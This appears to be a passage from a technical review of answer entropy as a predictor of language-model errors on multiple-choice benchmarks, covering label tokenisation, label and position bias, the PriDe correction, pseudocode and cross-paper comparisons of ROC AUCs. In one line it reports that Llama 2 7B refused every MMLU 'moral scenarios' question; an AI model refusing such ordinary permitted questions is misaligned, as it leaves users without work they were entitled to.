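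Examples in the prompt are riskier. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave models opinion questions with a sample question whose answer was "C". For Llama 2 70B, C was then the most probable label about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a single letter. Solved questions can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Llama model chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five. But Kadavath and colleagues found that a few solved examples improved calibration. A researcher who includes examples should therefore vary which label is correct, and use the same examples for every question so that the scores remain comparable.

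### Letters or digits

Labeling options with numbers causes a problem when a question has ten options. Some models, such as Llama 3, encode "10" as a single token, while others, such as Qwen2.5, split it into "1" and "0". When the label is split, the probability of the first token "1" covers both option 1 and option 10. If a model gives each of those options a probability of 0.5, the token "1" has a probability of 1 and the entropy at that position is zero, even though the model is evenly divided between two answers.

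The uncertainty appears one token later. After "1", the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "0" and 0.5 to ending its answer, so the entropy there is 0.693 nats. The probability of option 10 is the probability of "1" times the probability of "0" after it, and the probability of option 1 is the probability of "1" times the probability that the answer ends there. Calculating these requires a second reading of the model's token probabilities for every question. Sychev and colleagues mention that their answers were one or two tokens long, so the problem may have affected their scores.

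The letters A to J avoid this problem because each is a single token. A smaller drawback is that "A" and "I" are also English words. If a model begins its answer with "I think the answer is C", a program that reads only the first token will count the probability on "I" toward the ninth option.

Zheng and colleagues compared label styles on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across labels. A label's recall is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly, out of those where that label marks the correct answer. If the model has no preference among labels, the recalls should be about equal, so their standard deviation should be close to zero.

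| Labels | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on ARC | Bias on MMLU | Bias on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 67.2% | 84.3% | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| a, b, c, d | 67.0% | 83.1% | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 65.8% | 82.3% | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 66.5% | 82.4% | 8.1 | 4.0 |

Digits reduced the bias a little but lowered accuracy by one or two points, so capital letters are the better default with ten options.

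### Finding the answer token

The answer label isn't always the first token of the reply. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2 chat models always began with a space token, which made the label the second token. Google's Gemma 7B usually wrote "Answer: C", so its label came third. A researcher can let the model write a short reply, search it for the label and read the probabilities at that position. With an open model, the researcher can instead start the reply with "Answer:", and the next token will usually be the label.

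Chat models of that period often gave a written answer that disagreed with their first-token probabilities. *My Answer is C* tested six chat models on MMLU, asking for a single letter. It compared the label with the highest probability at the first token to the option chosen in the full written reply, which a trained classifier identified.

| Model | Answers that disagree | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
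|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Gemma 7B did worse still in *Look at the Text*. Its first-token answer differed from its written answer on 56.8% of questions, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the probability-based answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones. Reading the wrong token position therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

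Refusals explain some of the rest. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. When a model refuses, the answer labels still have probabilities, so a program will compute an entropy from them without any warning, even though the model never gives any of those answers.

These results are from 2024, and newer open models seem to keep to the format more reliably. Sychev and colleagues (2025) discarded badly formatted replies, which affected less than 5% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the two kinds of answer, because it shows only that most replies had the right form. Xiong and colleagues (2026) had their non-reasoning models produce exactly one token. This prevents later text from contradicting the label, but it also hides any refusal or change of answer that would have followed.

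The check takes little compute to repeat on a new model. A researcher can let the model write a few dozen tokens on each of a sample of questions and count how often the written answer differs from the most probable label. If the two differ on more than a few per cent of the sample, the prompt or the position where the entropy is measured needs fixing before the entropy is a useful measure of difficulty.

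For models that always reason before answering, the entropy has to be measured after the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues gave their models up to 512 tokens, told them to end with "Answer:" and a letter, and took the probabilities right after "Answer:". This entropy measures the uncertainty left after the reasoning, so it isn't comparable with the entropy of a direct answer.

### Merging variants of the same label

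A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same label, such as "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. Since the model can generate only one of them at a given position, the probability of choosing option A is the sum of their probabilities.

Zotos and colleagues kept only the most probable variant of each label. This usually gives almost the same result as adding the variants, because one variant commonly has nearly all the probability. The results can differ when the model splits its probability between variants. Suppose "A" has 0.30 and the version with a space has 0.28, while the two versions of B have 0.40 and 0.02. Taking the larger variant makes B the top answer, by 0.40 to 0.30, while adding the variants makes A the top answer, by 0.58 to 0.42. The option entropy is 0.68 nats either way, but the researcher grades a different answer.

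Full-vocabulary entropy treats variants of the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space, as different outcomes. If a model splits all its probability evenly between these two variants, the entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as for an even split between two different answers.

### Full vocabulary or options only

The choice of vocabulary matters most when a model doesn't start with a label. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.98 at the first token and each of four labels has 0.005. The full-vocabulary entropy is

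−0.98 ln 0.98 − 4 × 0.005 ln 0.005 = 0.020 + 0.106 = 0.126 nats

This would normally indicate an easy question. Option entropy rescales the probabilities of the four labels to 0.25 each, which gives 1.386 nats, the maximum for four options. The same reply therefore makes the question very easy by one version of the score and as hard as possible by the other.

The two versions are related by a simple formula. Let m be the label mass, meaning the total probability of all the labels. Then

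full-vocabulary entropy = h(m) + m × (option entropy) + (1 − m) × (entropy among the other tokens)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as in Fano's inequality. (The formula assumes one token per label.) The first term is the uncertainty about whether the model will start with a label at all. In the example, m is 0.02, so the option entropy of 1.386 contributes only 0.028 nats. The other 0.098 comes from h(m), which has nothing to do with the question's content.

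The error can also go the other way. If "A" has a probability of 0.5 and "The" and "Sure" have 0.25 each, the full-vocabulary entropy is 1.040 nats, but the option entropy is zero because "A" is the only label with any probability.

Option entropy and full-vocabulary entropy differ even when a model puts nearly all its probability on the option labels. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.99 and the other labels have none. The option entropy is zero, but the full-vocabulary entropy is at least 0.056 nats, and it could reach 0.171 nats if the remaining 0.01 were spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. This difference could change the ranking of easy questions, since many of a model's correct answers have entropies close to zero.

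Full-vocabulary entropy needs no list of labels, and it also reflects the chance that the model will do something other than answer. Option entropy has a known maximum, ignores differences in formatting and can be computed from the 20 tokens that a provider returns. Option entropy is the better default for comparing questions, but it should be reported with the label mass. An option entropy of 1.386 means little if the labels hold only 2% of the probability, because such small probabilities may not reflect what the model would answer if it had to choose. It is better to rerun questions with a low label mass using a stricter prompt than to score them.

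### Letting the model say that it doesn't know

Some prompts let the model decline to answer. Goncharov and colleagues tested an instruction to return 0 unless the model was certain of the answer, and a variant that used the words "if you know the answer" instead. The option had little effect on how well entropy predicted errors on MMLU-Pro. The ROC AUC went from 0.72 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.72 to 0.74 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.75 to 0.74 for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, and stayed at 0.80 for Phi-4.

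Accuracy rose more, from 49% to 60% for the Mistral model and from 51% to 58% for Phi-4. But Goncharov and colleagues left out the "0" replies, so each model's accuracy covered only the questions it answered. The ROC AUCs with and without the "0" option also come from different sets of questions, so they are hard to compare.

A score for question difficulty has to cover the questions that a model declines, since they are probably among the hardest. Full-vocabulary entropy can be low for these questions. Suppose "0" is an extra option for declining, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and each of the four real options 0.025. The full-vocabulary entropy is only 0.46 nats, while the option entropy over the four real options is 1.386 nats. The simplest solution is to leave out the extra option. A researcher who wants to keep it can record the probability of "0" as a separate score and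 compute the entropy over the real options.

Sychev and colleagues and Goncharov and colleagues both excluded badly formatted replies. If such replies are more common on hard questions, excluding them changes what the score is tested on, so a report should state how many there were.

### Questions with different numbers of options

MMLU-Pro questions have three to ten options, so the maximum option entropy varies from 1.099 to 2.303 nats. For a question with n options, dividing the entropy by ln n gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model has no preference among the options.

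Because of the division, normalised scores can differ even when the model is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose a calibrated model is evenly split between two options and has ruled out the others. It will be wrong half the time, and its raw entropy will be 0.693 nats, however many options there are. But its normalised score will be 0.63 with three options and 0.30 with ten. Conversely, blind guesses always have a normalised score of 1, although they are wrong 67% of the time with three options and 90% of the time with ten.

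Normalised entropy is therefore useful for measuring how undecided a model is given the available options, and for keeping the number of options from dominating the ranking. Raw entropy stays closer to the expected error. If the question set is large enough, comparing only questions with the same number of options removes the need to choose between the two measures. Otherwise, it makes sense to report both.

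### Label and position bias

Models favour some answer letters regardless of the options' content. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC and a set of common-sense questions. On 1,000 MMLU questions with right answers divided equally among the four letters, the 30-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised its accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

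This could be a preference for the letter A (label bias) or for whatever comes first (position bias). To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labeled B, D, A, C. On MMLU, the bias of GPT-3.5-Turbo barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. They then removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The bias fell to 1.0, so most of it came from the letters. Position bias also existed, but it varied irregularly across models and tasks.

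Removing the letters is a poor remedy because it usually lowered accuracy and leaves no single answer token to measure. Telling the model to consider the options without bias didn't reduce the bias (6.1), and chain of thought reduced it only to 4.5.

For answer entropy, the danger is that a strong preference for one label looks like knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with two options, X and Y, and gives 0.9 to whichever comes first. Its entropy is 0.325 nats, the same as if it were 90% sure of the answer. Running the question in both orders reveals the difference:

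| Behaviour | Probability of X when X is first | Probability of X when Y is first | Mean entropy of the two runs | Entropy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first option | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Favours X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The last column is the entropy after averaging each option text's probability over the two orders. In the first row, X and Y both average 0.5, which gives 0.693 nats. The difference between the last two columns, 0.368 nats in that row, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the answer depends on the order. Knowing which order the model saw reduces the uncertainty about its choice by this amount on average. The divergence is zero only when the model gives each option text the same probability in every order.

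Averaging treats the first two rows alike, which is correct for predicting errors, because both models will be right half the time if the right answer is equally likely to come first or second. A researcher who averages should also use the averaged probabilities to determine which answer to mark as right or wrong.

The order effect may itself be a useful sign of difficulty. Zotos and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were more likely to be right when they chose the same option regardless of its position. They found the same tendency in their own data and used this consistency as a second measure of uncertainty. Storing the mean entropy and the divergence separately preserves information about the order effect.

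Zotos and colleagues averaged over all six orders of their three options. This is impractical on MMLU-Pro, where ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders. The usual substitute is cyclic permutation, which moves every option text along by one label at a time, with the last returning to the start, until each text has appeared once under each label. This takes as many runs as there are options.

The entropy of the averaged probabilities is never lower than the mean entropy of the separate runs. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over cyclic orders clearly flattened the probabilities and changed even some confident answers. A cut-off chosen for single-order entropies will therefore flag too many questions if the scores come from averaged probabilities.

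### The PriDe correction

Running MMLU-Pro in every cyclic order takes about 114,000 runs instead of 12,032. Zheng and colleagues developed a cheaper method, PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation"). It assumes that the probability a model gives to a label is proportional to the product of two factors:

observed probability of label ∝ preference for the label × belief in the option text

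The preference, which they call the prior, includes both label and position bias. PriDe estimates it from a small sample and then removes it from the other questions:

1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and run each in every cyclic order.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over those orders. Each option text has appeared under that label once, so the texts contribute the same amount to every label's average. What distinguishes the labels is the model's preference.
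3. Apply the softmax to these averages to get the prior for that question, then average the priors over the sample.
4. Run every other question once, divide each label's probability by its prior and rescale the results to add up to one.

This works when the assumption holds, as a two-option example shows. Suppose the model's preference is 0.7 for label A and 0.3 for label B, and its belief is 0.8 for answer X and 0.2 for answer Y. With X under A and Y under B, multiplying preference by belief gives 0.56 for A and 0.06 for B, which rescale to 0.903 and 0.097. With the answers swapped, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, which rescale to 0.368 and 0.632. Averaging the log probabilities for each label across the two runs and applying the softmax recovers the original preference of 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the first run's probabilities by these values and rescaling recovers the belief of 0.8 for X and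 0.2 for Y.

The entropy in the first run was 0.318 nats, which made the model look more certain than it was. The corrected entropy is 0.500 nats. Averaging the probabilities over both orders would have given 0.542 nats, which is slightly too high because the average still includes some of the difference between the orders.

On MMLU-Pro, a 5% sample would bring the total to roughly 17,000 runs. The method needs no answer key, so it keeps one of the main advantages of answer entropy. The estimated priors were stable for samples from 2% to 20% of the questions. They also carried over between subjects, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

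PriDe's weak point is that it assumes one preference applies to every question. It also can't correct probabilities read at the wrong token. In *Look at the Text*, the written answers of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B disagreed with the first token more than half the time, and they were less biased than the first-token answers even after PriDe was applied to the latter. Zheng and colleagues tested at most five options and measured bias and accuracy, so their results don't establish that PriDe makes entropy a better predictor of errors on ten-option questions. Cyclic averaging assumes less and is practical for a few hundred questions, but PriDe makes more sense for many thousands.

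### The procedure as pseudocode

The version below uses letters, option entropy and cyclic averaging. For a quick single-order score, run only one randomly chosen order per question.

```
before the main run:
    confirm that the model returns probabilities for the labels
    on a sample, compare the most probable label with the written answer

for each question with n options:
    for each of the n cyclic orders:
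        ask for the letter of the correct option and nothing else
        find the answer token and read its probabilities
        for each label:
            p[label] = sum over its variants ("A", " A", "a")
        mass = sum of p over the n labels
        q[option text] = p[label of that text] / mass
        store q, mass and entropy(q)

    average = mean of q over the n orders
    answer = option text with the highest average
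    score = entropy(average)
    order_effect = score - mean of the stored entropies
    if n varies between questions:
        normalised_score = score / ln(n)
    if mass is low in any order:
        flag the question and rerun it with a stricter prompt

report with the scores:
    exact model version and numerical precision
    full prompt, label style and position of the answer token
    number of questions flagged, refused or excluded
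```

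## How well it predicts a model's own errors on knowledge questions

The two most direct tests of whether answer entropy predicts a model's own errors, by Sychev and colleagues and by Goncharov and colleagues, both use MMLU-Pro. Entropy predicts errors well in biology but much less well in history and law. It should do well in both biology and history, because they depend mostly on facts that a model has either stored or not.

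### Four models on MMLU-Pro

Sychev and colleagues tested Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), a Mistral model (24 billion) and two Qwen models (1.5 billion and 72 billion). The table gives the ROC AUC of full-vocabulary entropy in each subject, sorted from highest to lowest for the largest model.

| Subject | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
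| Economics | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Computer science | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Other | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Psychology | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Health | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Philosophy | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Physics | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Business | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Engineering | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
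| Chemistry | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **All questions** | **0.77** | **0.70** | **0.58** | **0.52** |

Suppose a model answers half of its questions wrong and we flag the half with the highest entropy. If the entropies of right and wrong answers can be rescaled to two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.77 means that about 70% of the flagged answers are wrong. An AUC of 0.58 gives about 56%, and 0.52 gives about 51%, hardly better than the 50% expected from flagging at random.

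Entropy predicted errors better for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one. Sychev and colleagues plotted the entropies of six Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The entropies of right answers clustered near zero in the largest models, while those of right and wrong answers mostly overlapped in the smallest. Size doesn't explain the differences between families, though, since entropy predicted errors much better for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen than for either Phi-4 or Mistral.

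To plot calibration curves in the same paper, Sychev and colleagues converted entropy into a confidence score by normalising and inverting it, so that zero entropy became a confidence of 1. They grouped the scores into bins and compared confidence with accuracy in each. All four models looked overconfident, especially where confidence was high. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence for Qwen 1.5B, but it fluctuated for Mistral and differed widely from confidence in the middle bins for Qwen 72B. The model with the best ROC AUC was therefore not the best calibrated.

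It's hard to know how much of this overconfidence is real, because inverted entropy isn't a probability of being right. A calibrated model that gives ten options equal probability has an entropy of 2.303 nats and will be right 10% of the time. If its entropy is divided by the maximum for ten options and then inverted, its confidence is 0. If the divisor is instead the maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 11.5 nats, its confidence is 0.80 and it looks very overconfident. The choice of divisor doesn't affect whether accuracy rises as entropy falls, so the curves' shape is a better guide than their height to how well entropy predicts errors.

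### Biology, law and "knowledge-dependent" subjects

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in "knowledge-dependent domains" but not on questions that require reasoning. Their main example is Phi-4, with an AUC of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. The biology results support the claim about knowledge-dependent domains well. Biology had the highest AUC for three of the models and tied with psychology for the highest for Mistral.

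Law is an exception, because it demands a great deal of knowledge yet had the lowest AUC of all 14 subjects for Phi-4 and Qwen 1.5B and the second lowest, just above history, for Qwen 72B. With 1,101 law questions, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is a little under 0.02, so Phi-4's 0.50 is too far below its overall 0.58 to be due to chance. The history result is less certain because there are only 381 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.03.

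Average AUC is higher in the subjects that rely mostly on knowledge (biology, psychology, health, philosophy, history and law) than in the four most quantitative ones (physics, chemistry, engineering and mathematics). The difference is only 0.02 for Phi-4 and Qwen 72B and 0.04 for Qwen 1.5B. It is larger for Mistral, at 0.12, mainly because Mistral's AUC was below 0.5 in three of the quantitative subjects. For most of these models, AUC varies much more among the knowledge subjects than between the two groups.

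Law questions may ask for something other than recall. Sychev and colleagues reprint a question about the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who distinguished a "grand" from a "formal" style of legal reasoning. It asks which of four criticisms of this distinction is the most compelling. A model could have learned Llewellyn's work well and still give two criticisms similar probabilities, or it could give a high probability to one that the question-writer thought weaker. Other law questions describe a dispute and ask how a rule applies to it, which takes both knowledge and reasoning. This explanation is conjecture because neither paper examines the law questions separately, but it suggests that a subject's label is a poor guide to whether its questions test recall.

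Entropy predicted the model's errors best in biology, and usually predicted them well in economics and psychology. "Knowledge subjects" is too broad a name for these three subjects.

### Higher scores in the second paper

Goncharov and colleagues repeated the measurement with direct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini, the larger Phi-4 and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. They also reported accuracy, which the first paper left out. Each cell below gives the ROC AUC, then the model's accuracy.

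| Subject | Qwen 3B | Phi-4-mini | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.79 / 59% | 0.85 / 67% | 0.90 / 80% | 0.81 / 74% |
| Psychology | 0.77 / 51% | 0.84 / 57% | 0.84 / 74% | 0.79 / 66% |
| Economics | 0.77 / 44% | 0.79 / 55% | 0.85 / 68% | 0.77 / 62% |
| Health | 0.69 / 39% | 0.71 / 43% | 0.78 / 64% | 0.75 / 61% |
| Philosophy | 0.66 / 33% | 0.71 / 39% | 0.77 / 61% | 0.71 / 53% |
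| History | 0.66 / 36% | 0.68 / 39% | 0.76 / 62% | 0.69 / 54% |
| Law | 0.63 / 24% | 0.64 / 29% | 0.69 / 47% | 0.69 / 41% |
| **All questions** | **0.72 / 33%** | **0.72 / 40%** | **0.80 / 51%** | **0.75 / 49%** |

Biology again had the highest AUC for every model, and law had the lowest or close to it. AUCs for physics, chemistry, engineering, business and mathematics ranged from 0.62 to 0.75, so a direct answer's entropy carries some information about errors even in subjects where the model would normally need to work through a calculation.

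Entropy tended to predict errors best in the subjects where the model was most accurate. Across the 14 subjects, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUC is about 0.9 for Phi-4, 0.8 for Phi-4-mini, 0.7 for Mistral and 0.6 for Qwen 3B. Law is an exception for Phi-4, which was more accurate in law than in engineering (47% against 43%) but had a lower AUC (0.69 against 0.74).

Lucky guesses account for part of the pattern. If a model knows some answers with certainty and guesses blindly among ten options on the rest, its lucky guesses have the same high entropy as its wrong answers. When it knows 80% of the answers, only 2% of all its answers are lucky guesses, and the AUC is 0.99. When it knows 30%, lucky guesses are 7% of all its answers and 19% of its right ones, and the AUC falls to 0.91. For Phi-4, the drop from biology to chemistry, its least accurate subject, was much larger,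 from 0.90 to 0.70. Lucky guesses can't explain all of that drop, so Phi-4 must also have made more confident mistakes in chemistry, given more hesitant right answers, or both.

### Two results for Phi-4

Phi-4's overall AUCs, 0.58 in the first paper and 0.80 in the second, are hard to reconcile. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with around 12,000 questions the standard error is only about 0.005. In the flagging example above, the higher AUC would raise the share of flagged answers that are wrong from 56% to 72%. Goncharov and colleagues cite the earlier paper as support for using entropy but don't discuss the difference between the two AUCs.

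Mistral's AUC rose by about as much as Phi-4's between the two papers, but the Qwen results are consistent. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.72 in the second paper, between the 0.70 and 0.77 that the 1.5- and 72-billion-parameter models scored in the first. Some difference between the two set-ups seems to have affected Phi-4 and Mistral but not Qwen.

That makes some explanations less likely, although all of them are conjecture:

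- **Two-digit labels.** Qwen2.5 is one of the models that split "10" into two tokens, yet the Qwen models had the highest AUCs in the first paper, so this problem is unlikely to be the main cause.
- **Model version.** The first paper may have used the base version of Mistral, which might follow the answer format less reliably. This could explain the change for Mistral but not for Phi-4, which both papers name without specifying a variant.
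- **Grading errors.** Marking some right answers as wrong, and the reverse, pulls the AUC towards 0.5. For a model that is right about half the time, random marking errors would have to affect 37% of its answers to reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.58. Such a large error should have been obvious from the accuracies, but the first paper doesn't give any.
- **Prompt and token position.** Goncharov and colleagues print their answering prompt, but Sychev and colleagues print only the prompts for their judge model. If Phi-4 and Mistral gave some probability to a space or an introductory word, full-vocabulary entropy would partly measure uncertainty about formatting. Models differ in these habits, which would fit the pattern of who was affected.

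The last explanation seems the most plausible. Sychev and colleagues discarded few replies for bad formatting, but this is compatible with that explanation, because a reply can have the right format even if the model came close to starting it differently. Whatever the cause, it did more than add random noise, which would push the AUC towards 0.5. Mistral's AUC in physics was 0.44, more than three standard errors below 0.5, so in that run its wrong physics answers tended to have lower entropy than its right ones.

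The AUC of 0.80 deserves more weight because anyone can recompute it. Goncharov and colleagues published the prompt, accuracies and token probabilities. Both papers link to their code, and running Phi-4 through both versions would be the most direct way to find out why their results differ. Someone who only wants to use the score can run a smaller check on 300 questions. If the model gets half of them wrong, the standard error of an AUC of 0.80 is under 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a result like the first paper's from one like the second's.

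### What pooling subjects does to the score

The AUC for the whole benchmark rises if entropy identifies the harder questions within a subject, but it also rises if entropy is just higher in subjects where the model makes more mistakes.

An extreme case shows how large the second effect can be. A model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects and gets 80 right in the first and 30 in the second. Its entropy is low throughout the first subject and high throughout the second. Within each subject, it says nothing about which answers are wrong, so the AUC there is 0.5. Pooling the subjects gives 90 wrong answers and 110 right ones, or 9,900 pairs:

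| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second subject | First subject | 70 × 80 = 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Second subject | Second subject | 70 × 30 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| First subject | First subject | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 |
| First subject | Second subject | 20 × 30 = 600 | 0 |

Pairs from the same subject get half credit, as ties do. The total is 7,450 out of 9,900, which gives a pooled AUC of 0.75. This is as high as Mistral's AUC in the second paper, even though the score can't distinguish difficult questions from easy ones within either subject.

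On MMLU-Pro, nearly all the comparisons that determine the AUC are between questions from different subjects. Based on Phi-4's accuracies from Goncharov and colleagues, only about 7% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer come from the same subject. Ranking questions only by Phi-4's error rate in their subject would give an AUC of about 0.66. This ranking needs an answer key, so it isn't a practical alternative to entropy, but it shows how far subject differences alone can raise the AUC above 0.5.

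Pooling subjects appears to inflate the real AUCs much less than in the example. In the second paper, the simple average of Phi-4's 14 subject AUCs is 0.77, compared with 0.80 for all questions together. For the other three models, pooling adds between 0.01 and 0.02. Entropy therefore does identify difficult questions within subjects. However, the subject labels are broad, and "health" or "other" could contain both easy and hard topics, which would produce the same inflation on a smaller scale.

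Pooling can also lower the AUC. In the first paper, the overall AUCs for Phi-4 and Mistral are each about 0.02 below the average of their per-subject AUCs. This happens if entropy does not rise, or falls, in subjects where the model makes more mistakes. Pooling raised the AUC for both Qwen models in that paper, which is another sign that something unusual affected the Phi-4 and Mistral runs.

Whether pooling subjects is a problem depends on how the score will be used. Someone with a mix of biology and chemistry questions benefits from a score that is higher for chemistry questions in general, but a teacher choosing the 20 hardest questions from a biology test needs the within-subject figure.

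In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tried to estimate a model's accuracy on entire benchmarks from the entropy of its written-out answers to science and mathematics problems. They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They summarised the token entropies of each answer in 11 statistics, then trained a classifier on two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, to predict whether an answer was right. For most models, averaging the classifier's predictions within each of the eight remaining benchmarks ranked those benchmarks in nearly the right order of accuracy. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.76 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 1.00 for Phi-3.5-mini.

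Single answers were harder to judge. For Phi-3.5-mini, the highest entropy in an answer had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.80 on the three benchmarks for which Memoli Buffa and Del Corro give details. No single statistic was best for every model and benchmark. These entropies come from long answers instead of single tokens, and the classifier was trained with an answer key. Still, the contrast illustrates that a good ranking of question sets doesn't guarantee an equally good ranking of individual questions.

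### Asking another model to rate the question

An alternative to entropy is to have a judge model rate each question. This also requires no answer key, and the rating could in principle take into account everything a reader sees in the question. In Sychev and colleagues' test, a Mistral judge rated each question's educational level, once as a number from 0 to 1 and once as a category. The ratings predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49 for both models they report.

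Goncharov and colleagues had the same judge assess its own ratings and kept only those it scored at least 9 out of 10. The results were only slightly better. Across the four models, ratings of educational level had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.53, and ratings of the number of reasoning steps had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.57. On the same questions, entropy had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

The educational levels predicted Phi-4's errors poorly because its accuracy was nearly the same at three of the four levels. It correctly answered 50% of the questions labelled "high school and easier", 52% of the undergraduate questions and 50% of the graduate questions. Its accuracy was lower only on the postgraduate questions, at 40%.

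The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. With only three or four categories, many questions receive the same rating, and ties pull the AUC towards 0.5. A numerical scale should reduce ties, but the numerical ratings in the first paper did no better. The judge also gives a question the same rating whichever model will answer it, while entropy comes from the answering model and can reflect that model's particular gaps. These results therefore show that this judge, with these prompts, predicted other models' errors poorly, but not whether its ratings match what students find difficult.

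### Independent tests and newer models

The same researchers wrote both papers. The closest independent test on factual recall is Gabriel and Wang's *The First Token Knows* (2026). They used open questions instead of multiple choice, and measured entropy at the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping spaces and phrases such as "Answer:". They calculated it over the 100 most likely tokens, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. When a model is asked who wrote *Hamlet*, for example, the entropy is lower if most of the probability is on one name instead of spread over several.

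The study tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 questions from each of two collections. The AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and from 0.73 to 0.79 on TriviaQA. These figures are close to those of Goncharov and colleagues, although the team, questions and answer format were different.

Gabriel and Wang also compared first-token entropy with methods that require more computation. One method sampled ten more answers and used a second model to count how many meant the same as the original. Its AUC averaged 0.79 across the six combinations of model and collection, compared with 0.82 for first-token entropy. Entropy's advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six, so the two methods appear about equally good, but entropy requires far less computation. Asking the models to state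 their confidence as a number did worse, with an average AUC of 0.70.

Unlike on MMLU-Pro, higher accuracy didn't come with higher AUC here. The models answered only 24% of the PopQA questions correctly on average, compared with 59% on TriviaQA, but entropy predicted errors better on PopQA. This is probably because the questions have no options to choose from, so few correct answers are lucky guesses even when accuracy is low. Pooling might also contribute, because PopQA combines several fixed kinds of question, such as those about a person's occupation or a film's director, and some kinds may be much easier than others.

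On open questions, unlike those with option labels, two correct answers may start with different tokens, such as a first name and a surname. This raises the entropy even if the model puts nearly all its probability on one person. Gabriel and Wang also used another Qwen model to grade the answers. Their paper is recent, but the models they tested date from 2024.

There is less evidence from 2026 models, and it often concerns the probability of the top answer rather than entropy. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested several models on specialist medical exam questions and case descriptions. For Microsoft-Decision-1, the probability of the chosen answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.81, although the model was badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.33. Another model, Jev, made 12 errors on the Spanish exam questions, and flagging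 answers with a probability below 0.9 would have caught 10 of them. The usefulness of that cut-off also depends on how many right answers it would have flagged.

One comparison in the rheumatology study also had only four errors in each language, too few to judge how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. With four errors, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.13, regardless of the number of right answers. This problem will become more common as models improve. Testing answer entropy on a strong model requires questions that the model still gets wrong in reasonable numbers, and those may not be simple recall questions.

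### Entropy over plausible wrong answers

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt developed a different entropy score for open questions, called Q-DAPS, in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*. A model, by default Llama 3.3 70B, is given a question and its correct answer, lists up to 20 wrong answers, and rates the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. For the capital of China, it might list Shanghai and Shenzhen and rate Shanghai higher. Because models tend to list famous names first, the method then lowers the ratings of answers whose Wikipedia pages get many views. It rescales the ratings to sum to one, computes their entropy, and divides the result by the maximum possible entropy.

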